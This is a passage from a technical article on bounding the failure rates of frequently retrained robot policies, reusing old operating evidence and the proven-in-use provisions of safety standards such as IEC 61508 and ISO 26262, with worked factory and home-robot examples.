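| Weeks between releases | Hours per version | Lowest bound per hour | Multiple of injury benchmark | Multiple of death benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.6 | 1,800 |
| 4 | 400,000 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.65 | 450 |
| 26 | 2.6 million | 1.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.1 | 70 |
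| 104 | 10.4 million | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.025 | 17 |

If the maker releases a new version every four weeks, it can show that each version injures people no more often than the benchmark, but this takes 18 of the version's 28 days in use. The evidence for each version is strongest on the day the maker retires that version. A fleet of 10,000 robots would lower the bound tenfold, but it would expose ten times as many people to every new version.

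### Counting old evidence in part

Discarding the whole record is also hard to defend. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) point out that a small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so earlier operation is still relevant, though somewhat less so. They measure this relevance by φ, the assessor's confidence that the new version's failure rate is no higher than the old one's.

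Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, had studied this no-worse-than assumption for systems such as reactor protection software. By itself it supports very little. Suppose the old system is known to fail once in 1,000 demands and φ is 90%. The other 10% could belong to a system that fails every time, so the new system's expected failure probability could be as high as

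1 − 0.9 × 0.999 = 0.1009.

Testing soon rules out anything that bad. If the assessor is instead 99% confident that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, 1,000 failure-free demands on the new one lower the figure to 0.00104. But no amount of testing lowers it below 0.001, because a system that is "no worse" than the old one may be exactly as bad. To get a lower figure, the assessor needs reason to think that the old system may have failed much less often than once in 1,000 demands.

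Littlewood and colleagues also warn that it can be optimistic to use the old version's range of likely failure rates as the starting belief about the new one, although an assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse might regard this as cautious.

Suppose the old robot's rate of dangerous failure was equally likely to be one in 1,000 tasks or one in 10,000. If the same is true of the new robot, 5,000 tasks without a dangerous failure nearly rule out the higher rate, and the expected rate falls to about one in 9,100. Now suppose instead that retraining reduced the higher possible rate to one in 3,000 and left the lower one unchanged. The new robot is certainly no worse than the old one, but the same 5,000 tasks are weaker evidence against a rate of one in 3,000, so the expected rate falls only to about one in 6,400.

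Modest confidence in an improvement can therefore require more testing than ignoring the old system. In one of their examples, where φ is 90%, 100,000 clean demands are needed to support an expected failure probability of 1.14 × 10⁻⁴. A standard test that ignores the old system supports the same value as a 99% upper bound after 40,394 clean demands. The comparison is rough because an expected value and an upper bound are different measures. In another example, where φ is 100%, 100,000 clean demands support a value that the standard test would need 175,000 to support.

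### The paradox of the safer successor

Zhao and colleagues found the same effect in cars. In their earlier example, an assessor with 90% prior confidence in a car's design needed 69 million miles without a death to conclude that the car was at least as safe as human drivers. Suppose version A has driven those miles and the assessor is 80% confident that version B is no worse. By their formula, version B then needs about 177 million miles of its own (they round this to 170 million), roughly two and a half times as many as version A.

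The formula explains why. Let θ be the prior confidence that A's failure rate is at most ε, let p be the rate to be ruled out, and let a and b be the clean miles of A and B. The confidence that B's rate is at most p is at least G/(G + H + K), where

- G = (θ + φ − 1) × exp(−ε(a + b)), for both versions being as good as the designers intended;
- H = (1 − θ) × exp(−p(a + b)), for both versions just missing the target;
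- K = (1 − φ) × exp(−pb), for A being almost perfect while B just misses.

Clean miles on A reduce H but not K, because an almost perfect A would produce a clean record whatever B is like. Only miles on B reduce K. With θ at 90% and φ at 80%, the assessor starts with 70% confidence in B. Without A's miles, B would need 194 million clean miles, so A's record helps slightly. The result looks paradoxical because the 69 million miles for A were calculated from a starting confidence of 90% in A itself, and the assessor has stated no such confidence in B.

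The same formula shows what the monthly release would need. Suppose the last version finished its 400,000 hours without an injury, θ is 90%, the target is the injury benchmark, and ε is a hundredth of that benchmark.

| Confidence φ that the update is no worse | Clean hours the new version needs | Time for the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 282,000 | 20 days |
| 80% | 153,000 | 11 days |
| 90% | 81,000 | 6 days |
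| 95% | 16,000 | 1 day |
| 99% | 0 | none |

When φ is 50%, the old record is useless, because the rule of three needs only 260,000 hours without it. The method helps only when φ is well above 90%, because an assessor with 90% confidence in the new version itself would need 66,000 hours with no old record. For deaths, 400,000 hours are too few to matter. Even with φ at 99%, the new version would need about 52 million hours, or ten years of the fleet's work.

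Salako and colleagues generalised the method by letting the assessor state confidence in both versions. With 90% confidence in each and φ at 95%, their formula gives these requirements for a limit of one death in 100 million miles:

| Clean miles of version A | Clean miles version B needs |
|---|---|
| Almost none | 81 million |
| 76 million | 51 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

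Ignoring A's record would require 76 million miles. A very short record for A raises the requirement because, in the worst case, B can be good only if A is hopeless, and A's first few miles show that it isn't. A very long record also raises the requirement because it makes A look almost perfect, and in the worst case that is when B is most doubtful. Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes a superb old version makes a poor new one more likely. They suggest that the assessor may have left out a relevant belief, but warn against choosing which beliefs to state based on which give the best answer.

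*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives a more recent example, in which the season changes but the software stays the same. With θ at 80% and φ at 90%, 1,000 failure-free driving situations from before the change replace about 120 new ones. After 200 new situations, the old ones raise the confidence from 84.4% to 89.9%, and then the benefit levels off. These confidence levels may be too high, since the earlier formulas give about 83% and 85% for the same inputs. The assessor can support φ with weather and traffic data, in which adverse situations make up 14% of the total in winter and 9% in summer. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

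### What could justify φ for a learned policy

No comparable statistics exist for a retrained network. Salako and colleagues recommend basing φ on how often similar changes have made similar systems worse. A maker would need 29 harmless updates in a row, more than two years of monthly releases, to show with 95% confidence that at least 90% of its updates do no harm, and 59 to show the same for 95% of updates. The maker would also have to know that each update was harmless, but 400,000 hours are too few to detect a small increase in a rare injury rate.

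Small doubts about individual updates also add up. If a robot gets 13 updates a year, and each independently has a 95% chance of not making it worse, there is only a 51% chance that none of them makes it worse.

**A fixed test suite** requires fewer resources than the other checks. If the robot completes 3,000 scenes drawn at random from real use without a dangerous failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that its dangerous failure rate is below one in 1,000 tasks. Showing that it matches the injury benchmark would take 5.2 million three-minute tasks without such a failure. The suite also becomes less informative with reuse, because engineers keep adjusting the robot until it passes.

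Passing known cases is weak evidence that an update has introduced no new failures. Suppose an update introduces 20 faults, each of which injures someone in one task in a million. The robot would injure a person about once every 2,500 hours, but it would have an 82% chance of passing a suite of 10,000 random scenes. If φ was 80% before the test and every bad update was like this one, a pass would raise φ only to 83%.

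**A paired comparison** runs the old and new versions on the same scenes. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) uses the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) explains that a new model can make fewer errors overall and still fail on different cases. If the old robot fails in 100 scenes and the new one fails in 60, of which 40 are negative flips, then two-thirds of the new robot's failures are in scenes the old one handled correctly. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) calls that fraction the negative flip impact.

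Pairing saves many trials when failures are common. Detecting a fall in success from 70% to 60% takes about 356 separate trials of each version. If the new version fails in 12% of scenes where the old one succeeded and succeeds in 2% where the old one failed, about 108 pairs are enough to detect the same fall. Pairing doesn't save trials for dangerous failures, because bounding the rate of dangerous negative flips at the injury benchmark still takes 5.2 million pairs with no such flip.

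**Replaying logged situations** can reach such numbers, since 400,000 hours contain 8 million three-minute tasks. The maker feeds the recorded sensor data to the new policy and compares its choices with the old policy's. Salako and Muhammad say such a log should include the software version and the synchronised sensor data behind each decision.

If the new policy makes the same choices as the old one throughout a recorded task, the old outcome remains good evidence. After the first different choice, the rest of the recording no longer shows what would have happened under the new policy. A three-minute task at ten decisions a second involves 1,800 decisions, so if each has an independent 0.1% chance of differing, about 83% of tasks will contain at least one difference. For those tasks, the maker has to simulate what would have followed. Salako and Muhammad cite researchers who did this for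 automated cars, including how other road users might have reacted, but caution that such reconstructions depend on the model and may not be definitive.

**Limits on what retraining may alter** can support a higher φ than testing can. In *Dream to Remember* (2026), modules that serve a single task never change after their own training stage, so they cannot forget. If the robot still picks the right module and nothing else has changed, the old record for that task carries over almost in full. Low-rank fine-tuning sets a weaker limit by restricting training to a small set of adjustments. *Actions as Language* (2025) found that it preserved most of a model's general abilities. But small adjustments can still affect every situation, so this is evidence about average performance, not rare injuries.

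Evidence from the old robot carries over best when the update leaves the policy unchanged and adds an independent safety monitor. Salako and colleagues explain that the new system then fails only in situations where the old one also failed. This may not always hold, because a stop triggered by the monitor could itself cause harm, for example by freezing the robot while it is supporting someone.

### Freezing the model or starting again

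Certification bodies face this problem with ordinary software too. Ferreira, Kästner and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on security and aviation standards for *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019). The paper's criteria for comparing certification schemes include the reuse of evidence from earlier evaluations. A robot maker has three main choices.

Freezing the whole model means the existing evidence still applies and the upper bound on the failure rate can keep falling, but it leaves known faults unfixed. If the robots injured someone once in every 100,000 hours, the fleet of 1,000 would injure about 52 people a year. Holding back a version twice as safe would then lead to about 26 avoidable injuries a year.

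If the maker freezes only the safety functions, it can keep improving the policy while the evidence about the monitored stop keeps most of its value. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such a subsystem might justify treating the overall failure rate as constant through updates, but only as a first approximation, because retraining the core changes the failures the subsystem has to catch. The maker can check for such changes quickly. If the policy swings the arm dangerously once in 100 hours, the fleet produces about 1,000 such swings a week, enough to measure the new rate to within about 6%. A single test rig can repeat the 30,000 provoked demands in three weeks, using movements from the new policy. Neither the earlier evidence nor these checks cover hazards that the stop can't detect.

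Restarting with fewer robots limits the harm from a bad update. Under the bootstrapping rule for 80% prior confidence, each stage could add three times the hours already run. If 50 robots ran the new version in the first week, with other protection for the people nearby, 150 could run it in the second, 600 in the third and all 1,000 in the fourth, when the next version would be due. A version that injured someone once in 1,000 hours would hurt about five people in the first week, instead of about 100 if all 1,000 robots ran it. The first three weeks would have a 98% chance of exposing a version that injures someone once in 20,000 hours, but only a 55% chance if it injures someone once in 100,000 hours.

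These choices work best together. A maker could keep the safety functions fixed, retrain the policy every six months and start each new version on a small part of the fleet. Between versions, engineers could make urgent fixes by adding rules or separate modules, whose effects they can trace. The robot would learn more slowly, but each version would stay in use long enough to build up an informative injury record.

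## Proven-in-use credit under safety standards

Several safety standards let a company submit a product's operating record in place of some of the development documents it lacks, under a provision called "proven in use". For example, a pressure sensor may have worked in hundreds of factories for fifteen years without going through the development process that today's standards require. A robot maker with a long clean record would want the same credit for a learned policy.

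### What the standards normally require

Functional safety standards are engineering rules for equipment that must work correctly to keep people safe, such as the monitored stop on a robot arm. The most general is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). One of its main aims is to help committees write standards for particular products and industries, according to IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010).

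Engineers can calculate a circuit's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts, but a design mistake, such as a software fault, is in every copy from the start and has no failure rate to look up. IEC 61508 therefore prescribes methods for specifying, designing and testing the software. The standard doesn't require anyone to show that the finished software achieves the failure rate its safety function needs. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) call this an apparent oddity in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*.

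Proven in use is an alternative to these methods. Engineers call the normal path route 1S and the path through operating experience route 2S, as Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains. A designer who takes route 2S must still follow the rules on hardware architecture, calculate random hardware failures, and meet the requirements for how the system behaves when it detects a fault, according to an extract from the IEC's guidance that the automation company Omron reprints in its online knowledge base.

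In a talk that shares its title with the joint paper, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin (2016) argues for proven-in-use credit with the example of a lift in a mine shaft. In one version, the engineer says the software controlling the safety system has run for fifteen years without failing. In the other, the old software never failed either, but the company has rewritten it because it lacked the documents IEC 61508 requires. The new software has perfect documents, but this is its first trip. Most passengers would prefer the old software.

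### The conditions for credit

The mine lift is persuasive because the next trip is so much like the earlier ones. IEC 61508 sets conditions in part 2 that are meant to ensure this, and part 7 adds statistical guidance in its Annex D. 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) lists the minimum evidence a user needs. Together they come to this:

- **An identified configuration.** The user needs revision records for the device's built-in software and evidence of how the manufacturer controls changes.
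- **Similar conditions of use.** If the new conditions differ in any way, analysis and tests have to show that hidden design faults are still unlikely enough.
- **Reliable failure records.** A formal system must separate safe failures from dangerous ones, and someone must review the data regularly.
- **Enough operation.** The record must include the hours in use and give the claimed failure rate a sufficient statistical basis.

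The 61508 Association calls the requirements for proven-in-use credit "very demanding" and puts the final responsibility on the end user. Unlike a chemical plant, a family with a household robot can't employ people to keep the required records.

IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016), a technical specification, restricts proven-in-use claims for software to the two lowest safety integrity levels, SIL 1 and SIL 2. It also warns that hidden internal states can change how software runs even when its recorded inputs are the same, and that proof may be difficult when the inputs are analogue data or a clock signal. A robot's cameras, touch sensors and timers supply such inputs.

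ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, offers a similar route in part 8. The earlier product and its conditions of use must be the same as the new one's or have a great deal in common with them. Its formula for the required service time is

service time = (target mean time to failure) × χ²/2,

where χ² comes from a standard statistical table and depends on the confidence level and the number of failures. With no failures, χ²/2 equals −ln(1 − C), so this is the calculation behind the rule of three.

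### How many hours each level takes

Three divided by the upper limit for a safety function's level gives the failure-free operating hours needed to show with 95% confidence that the function fails less often than that limit. The last column assumes 1,000 robots that each run 5,000 hours a year.

| Level | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | Time for the fleet at 95% |
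|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁵ | 4.6 × 10⁵ | 22 days |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ | 4.6 × 10⁶ | 7 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁷ | 4.6 × 10⁷ | 6 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁸ | 4.6 × 10⁸ | 60 years |

*Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the same hours for all four levels. The table in Annex D appears to be ten times as strict. As reproduced by Analog Devices, it requires 30 million hours for SIL 2 at 95% confidence, because it divides three by the lower edge of the band, 10⁻⁷, instead of the upper edge. The same calculation gives 3 million hours for SIL 1 and 3 billion for SIL 4. One possible reason for using the lower edge is that a component is only part of a safety function and should use only a tenth of the function's allowed failure rate.

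ISO 26262 requires only 70% confidence, so showing that a component meets a limit of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour takes 12 million failure-free hours instead of the 30 million needed at 95%. A component exactly at the limit would pass 30% of the time instead of 5%. The railway standard EN 50129 recommends a million hours of operation for SIL 3 and SIL 4, along with at least two years' experience and detailed records of changes. By the rule of three, a million failure-free hours support a rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which meets only SIL 1. The railway figure can make sense as a supplement to other evidence, but it is not statistical proof of SIL 3 or SIL 4.

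### When software has a failure rate

Schäbe and Braband (2015), in *Basic requirements for proven-in-use arguments*, explain how software can have a failure rate even though it doesn't wear out. They treat a program as a fixed rule that turns its whole history of inputs into an output. A few of the possible histories lead to a wrong output. The outside world determines when one of them occurs, so the failures look random to an observer even though the program itself is predictable.

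Let Xᵢ(t) be the number of failures that fault i has caused by time t. The total is

X(t) = X₁(t) + X₂(t) + … + Xₙ(t).

A theorem by the mathematician Grigelionis shows that such a sum approaches a Poisson process, the constant-rate process that the rule of three assumes. In practice, this requires that:

- events outside the software trigger its faults at random;
- each fault is rarely triggered, and different faults act independently;
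- the pattern of triggering stays the same over time;
- the system restarts after a failure and carries on.

Schäbe and Braband set out practical requirements for proven-in-use credit. The component must have worked in an environment typical of its future use, and someone must have recorded every failure, all the time in use and any time out of service. After a bug fix, it usually counts as a different component.

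They test the approach on the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in at least six incidents from 1985 to 1987. They assume it delivered about 50,000 treatments without incident before the first overdose, and count each treatment as an operating hour. SIL 1 requires 300,000 hours, so a proven-in-use claim would have failed even the day before that overdose.

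The case also shows that how often a fault is triggered can change over time. One fault appeared only if the operator typed an unusual sequence of keys within eight seconds. Operators needed practice to work that fast, so the machine became more dangerous as they gained skill. By Schäbe and Braband's rough figures, all six incidents fell in the second half of about 100,000 treatments. If the failure rate had been constant, the chance of that would have been one in 64.

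Ariane 5 failed a different condition, that the new use must match the old one. The rocket reused a navigation system from Ariane 4, and Schäbe and Braband assume the system had completed 116 launches without an error. But Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, and a number grew too large for the software to convert. Because of this difference, the Ariane 4 launches were not useful evidence about the new rocket. Even without it, 116 launches without an error would have left a 95% upper bound of 2.6% on the probability of failure per launch.

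### The dispute over software statistics

Annex D recommends its statistical approach as "particularly appropriate" for operating systems, among other software. Ladkin calls this sentence "woefully misleading". Suppose a company has logged 100 million hours on an operating system without a failure of the function it cares about, over three times the hours SIL 3 requires. The system's behaviour depends on everything that has happened since it started up, so the only plausible independent trial is a whole run from start-up to shut-down, and hardly any run repeats exactly. Ladkin argues that the future inputs must have the same distribution as the past ones, and he can't see how anyone could show this.

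He insists on "identical" rather than "similar" because software can have, for example, a hidden maintenance mode in which it stops performing its safety function. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the supplier's records leave out the time spent in it because it isn't normal use. A customer whose inputs match the earlier ones except for that combination will see failures that the supplier's records didn't show. In another case, developers assured assessors that their software didn't depend on satellite navigation in any way, but it soon stopped working properly after the assessors switched on a jammer.

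Schäbe and Braband are less strict and accept assumptions that hold approximately and plausibly, as long as assessors check them. The reweighting calculation for a change in a robot's work partly supports their view, because it still gives a valid bound when the mix of situations shifts. But it gives no bound when a situation is new, as in the maintenance mode and Ariane 5 cases. The two sides therefore differ mostly over whether an assessor can rule out new situations.

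Many aerospace engineers avoid such statistics because, Ladkin reports, the necessary records mostly don't exist, the assumptions are impractically precise, and the method is easy to misuse. He agrees with all three reasons. A participant in *Qualifying SW as "proven in use"*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, writes that people generally find the data requirements overwhelming and that most doubt companies have good enough data even for SIL 2. In another discussion, *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, a critic of the Poisson model replies that engineers should find out which distribution their failures follow and use that. This is good advice for a component that fails now and then, but engineers can't identify the distribution from a record with no failures.

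*Software, the Urn Model, and Failure* reports that the method has worked for assessing protection software in British nuclear plants. A reactor's shut-down function suits the method well because the software returns to the same starting state after each demand and the target is only about one failure in 1,000 demands. Software with some memory can also qualify. A function that acts when a temperature rises too fast has to remember earlier readings, but Ladkin and Littlewood split it into a part that calculates the rise and a part that responds. The response depends only on the current value it receives, so each demand is a separate trial.

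### The conditions applied to a learned controller

A robot's configuration includes its network weights as well as its cameras, gripper and control software, so retraining produces a different component by Schäbe and Braband's standard. An online service the robot uses can also change without the owner knowing. A maker can solve this problem by freezing everything that affects movement and giving the complete set one version number.

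Similar conditions of use are much harder to establish, because owners keep inventing tasks. The IEC's guidance restricts credit to the functions and interfaces that meet the requirements, and the natural equivalent for a robot is to give credit one task at a time. A million hours of folding towels without failure would give no credit for cutting vegetables. Even within one task, the maker may not know which features of a scene the policy relies on. The developers in the jamming case missed a dependency in software they had written. Missed dependencies are more likely in a learned policy, because nobody wrote its rules.

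The failure records will also have gaps. Analog Devices lists several reasons why field data miss failures of ordinary components: users don't report minor ones, backup systems hide others, and software glitches disappear before anyone can reproduce them. All of these apply in a home. If owners report a fraction d of dangerous failures, the correction works as it does for failures that supervisors prevent, and T hours without a report give a 95% upper bound of

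3/(d × T).

To use this bound, the maker has to know d, which would take a survey or some independent check.

Schäbe and Braband allow internal random numbers, such as those a diffusion policy uses, and treat them like random external events. Memory is a bigger problem than this internal randomness. If a robot left a hot pan at the edge of a counter an hour ago, restarting the robot doesn't return the kitchen to a safe starting state. People also don't trigger faults at random. For example, a child who gets a funny reaction by grabbing the robot's arm may do it twenty more times.

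### A frozen policy in one plant

Suppose 20 robots load the same parts in one plant, each for 5,000 hours a year. The maker has frozen the policy. People work just outside a marked zone that the arms must not leave. A laser scanner, independent of the policy, stops any arm that leaves the zone and records the event. The task, people's positions and the lighting are the same every day.

This case comes close to meeting the conditions. The robots operate for a combined 100,000 hours a year, so three years without an arm leaving its zone would give the 300,000 hours needed to support a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour. If an arm left its zone once, they would need 474,000 hours, or almost five years. On the stricter reading of Annex D, they would need 30 years without an arm leaving its zone. If the plant introduces a new part in the meantime, the record for the old parts doesn't cover it.

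Three clean years still wouldn't turn the policy into a SIL 1 safety function. The record shows how rarely the policy creates this hazard, whereas a safety function has to prevent the hazard when it arises. The best use of the record is to estimate how often the stop will be needed. With 3,000 provoked demands and no miss, testers can show at 95% confidence that the stop misses fewer than one in 1,000. If the policy and the stop fail independently, arms leave the zone without stopping at most

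10⁻⁵ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁸ times per hour,

with at least 90% confidence in the two limits together. That is below the American death rate at work of 1.65 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, and many of these events would injure nobody. The plant gets there in three years because the claim covers one hazard, one task and one version.

### A home robot with monthly updates

Suppose a maker has 10,000 robots in homes, each working ten hours a week, and retrains the policy every four weeks. Each policy version accumulates 400,000 hours of use. If no owner reports an injury, the maker can divide three by 400,000 and claim a rate below one in about 133,000 hours, which is within the limit for SIL 1.

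However, remote operators control the robots for a third of the time, and owners report only one injury in ten. That leaves the equivalent of about 27,000 fully reported hours for the learned policy, and the bound becomes one injury in about 8,900 hours. This generously assumes that the hours operators handled were no more difficult than the rest.

A single correction factor can't account for the remaining problems. Some of next month's tasks will be new, so the record contains no hours of them. A home with a baby may have contributed no hours before the baby learned to crawl. By the time the record is complete, the maker has already replaced the version it describes. The claim fails on configuration, conditions of use and failure records, although the number of hours looked more than sufficient.

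### How current rules treat learned components

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI and functional safety, sorts AI technology by how far existing safety standards can cover it. Some technology can meet the standards directly, some needs extra measures, and some cannot meet them with any known measures. The report offers only guidance, and a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set requirements.

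Learned components could also fit within the existing failure-rate bands. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that many AI models are statistical models, so part of the allowance for dangerous random failures should cover the model's own errors. For example, a SIL 2 function may fail dangerously less than 10⁻⁶ times per hour. If its hardware accounts for 4 × 10⁻⁷ of that, 6 × 10⁻⁷ remains for the model. This approach counts the model's errors explicitly but doesn't make them easier to measure, since showing a rate that low from operation alone takes 5 million failure-free hours.

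UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, mainly vehicles, instead requires the developer to write a safety case and keep checking it against field data. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) describe it as part of a move towards standards that set outcomes without prescribing exactly how to demonstrate them. Their own templates for machine learning safety arguments include a separate one for changes to the system over time. With a safety case, a developer can claim partial credit for field evidence by writing down the reasons, instead of having to reach a fixed number of hours, but two assessors may accept very different amounts.

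Robot standards focus on the safety functions around the controller. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and the cells they work in, made the requirements for these functions more explicit. A maker can therefore let a learned policy choose the movements and keep the stop, speed limit and force limit outside it. This works less well for a two-legged robot, because cutting its power may make it fall on someone. Mint reports that the German maker Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to recover its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. If a learned policy does the balancing, it is part of the safety function, so its operating record bears directly on the robot's safety.

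According to ZDNet Korea, ISO's draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright, whatever their shape. ISO approved the project in May 2025 and, on the current schedule, would publish the standard around May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it, and a separate group has started work on datasets for humanoids. Until the standard appears, makers have to combine rules written for other machines. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, also finds that key safety standards lag behind the technology.

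European law similarly distinguishes the controller from its safety functions. The EU adopted a new Machinery Regulation in 2023, which applies from 20 January 2027. As adopted, it requires an outside body to assess machinery in which a machine-learning system with self-evolving behaviour ensures a safety function. This requirement doesn't cover a policy that only moves the arm, but the policy's maker still has to assess the risks it creates. The regulation sets no number of failure-free hours that would replace this risk assessment.

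### Partial credit

Under proven-in-use rules, a component that changes usually loses its entire record, even if the change was small. A new form of credit could preserve part of the record after retraining. For instance, a regulator could credit a new version with the old version's hours, up to the number the new version has completed itself. A new version with 50,000 failure-free hours could then be credited with at most 100,000, however long the old record was. If the old hours turned out to be irrelevant to the new version, the stated upper bound on its failure rate would be too low by at most a factor of two, which a regulator can allow for in advance.

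The main argument for partial credit is that the present rule wastes evidence and can discourage makers from fixing faults, because they lose their whole record when they do. Partial credit would also encourage makers to keep detailed logs, because they could claim only the hours they had labelled by task, version and whether people were present. It would help most early in a version's life, when its own record is shortest.

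One objection to the discount formula is that the company keeping the records benefits from every failure-free hour and also decides what counts as a failure, so the formula may look more scientific than its inputs justify. Without statistics on how often retraining does harm, a regulator would also have to choose the discount largely by judgment. The factor of two covers only errors about the old version, not unreported injuries or a new task that neither version has done.

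An independent audit would solve part of this problem. Thomas (2013) proposed that auditors certify how a company records failures and changes before the company can use proven-in-use software in a safety system, and check again every year. With audits, and with credit limited to logged tasks, the factory could reasonably keep counting part of its record after a small retraining. The home robot shouldn't get credit towards a required failure rate yet, because its injury reports are too incomplete for an auditor to certify. Its record can still help the maker find faults and decide how many homes the next version should enter.
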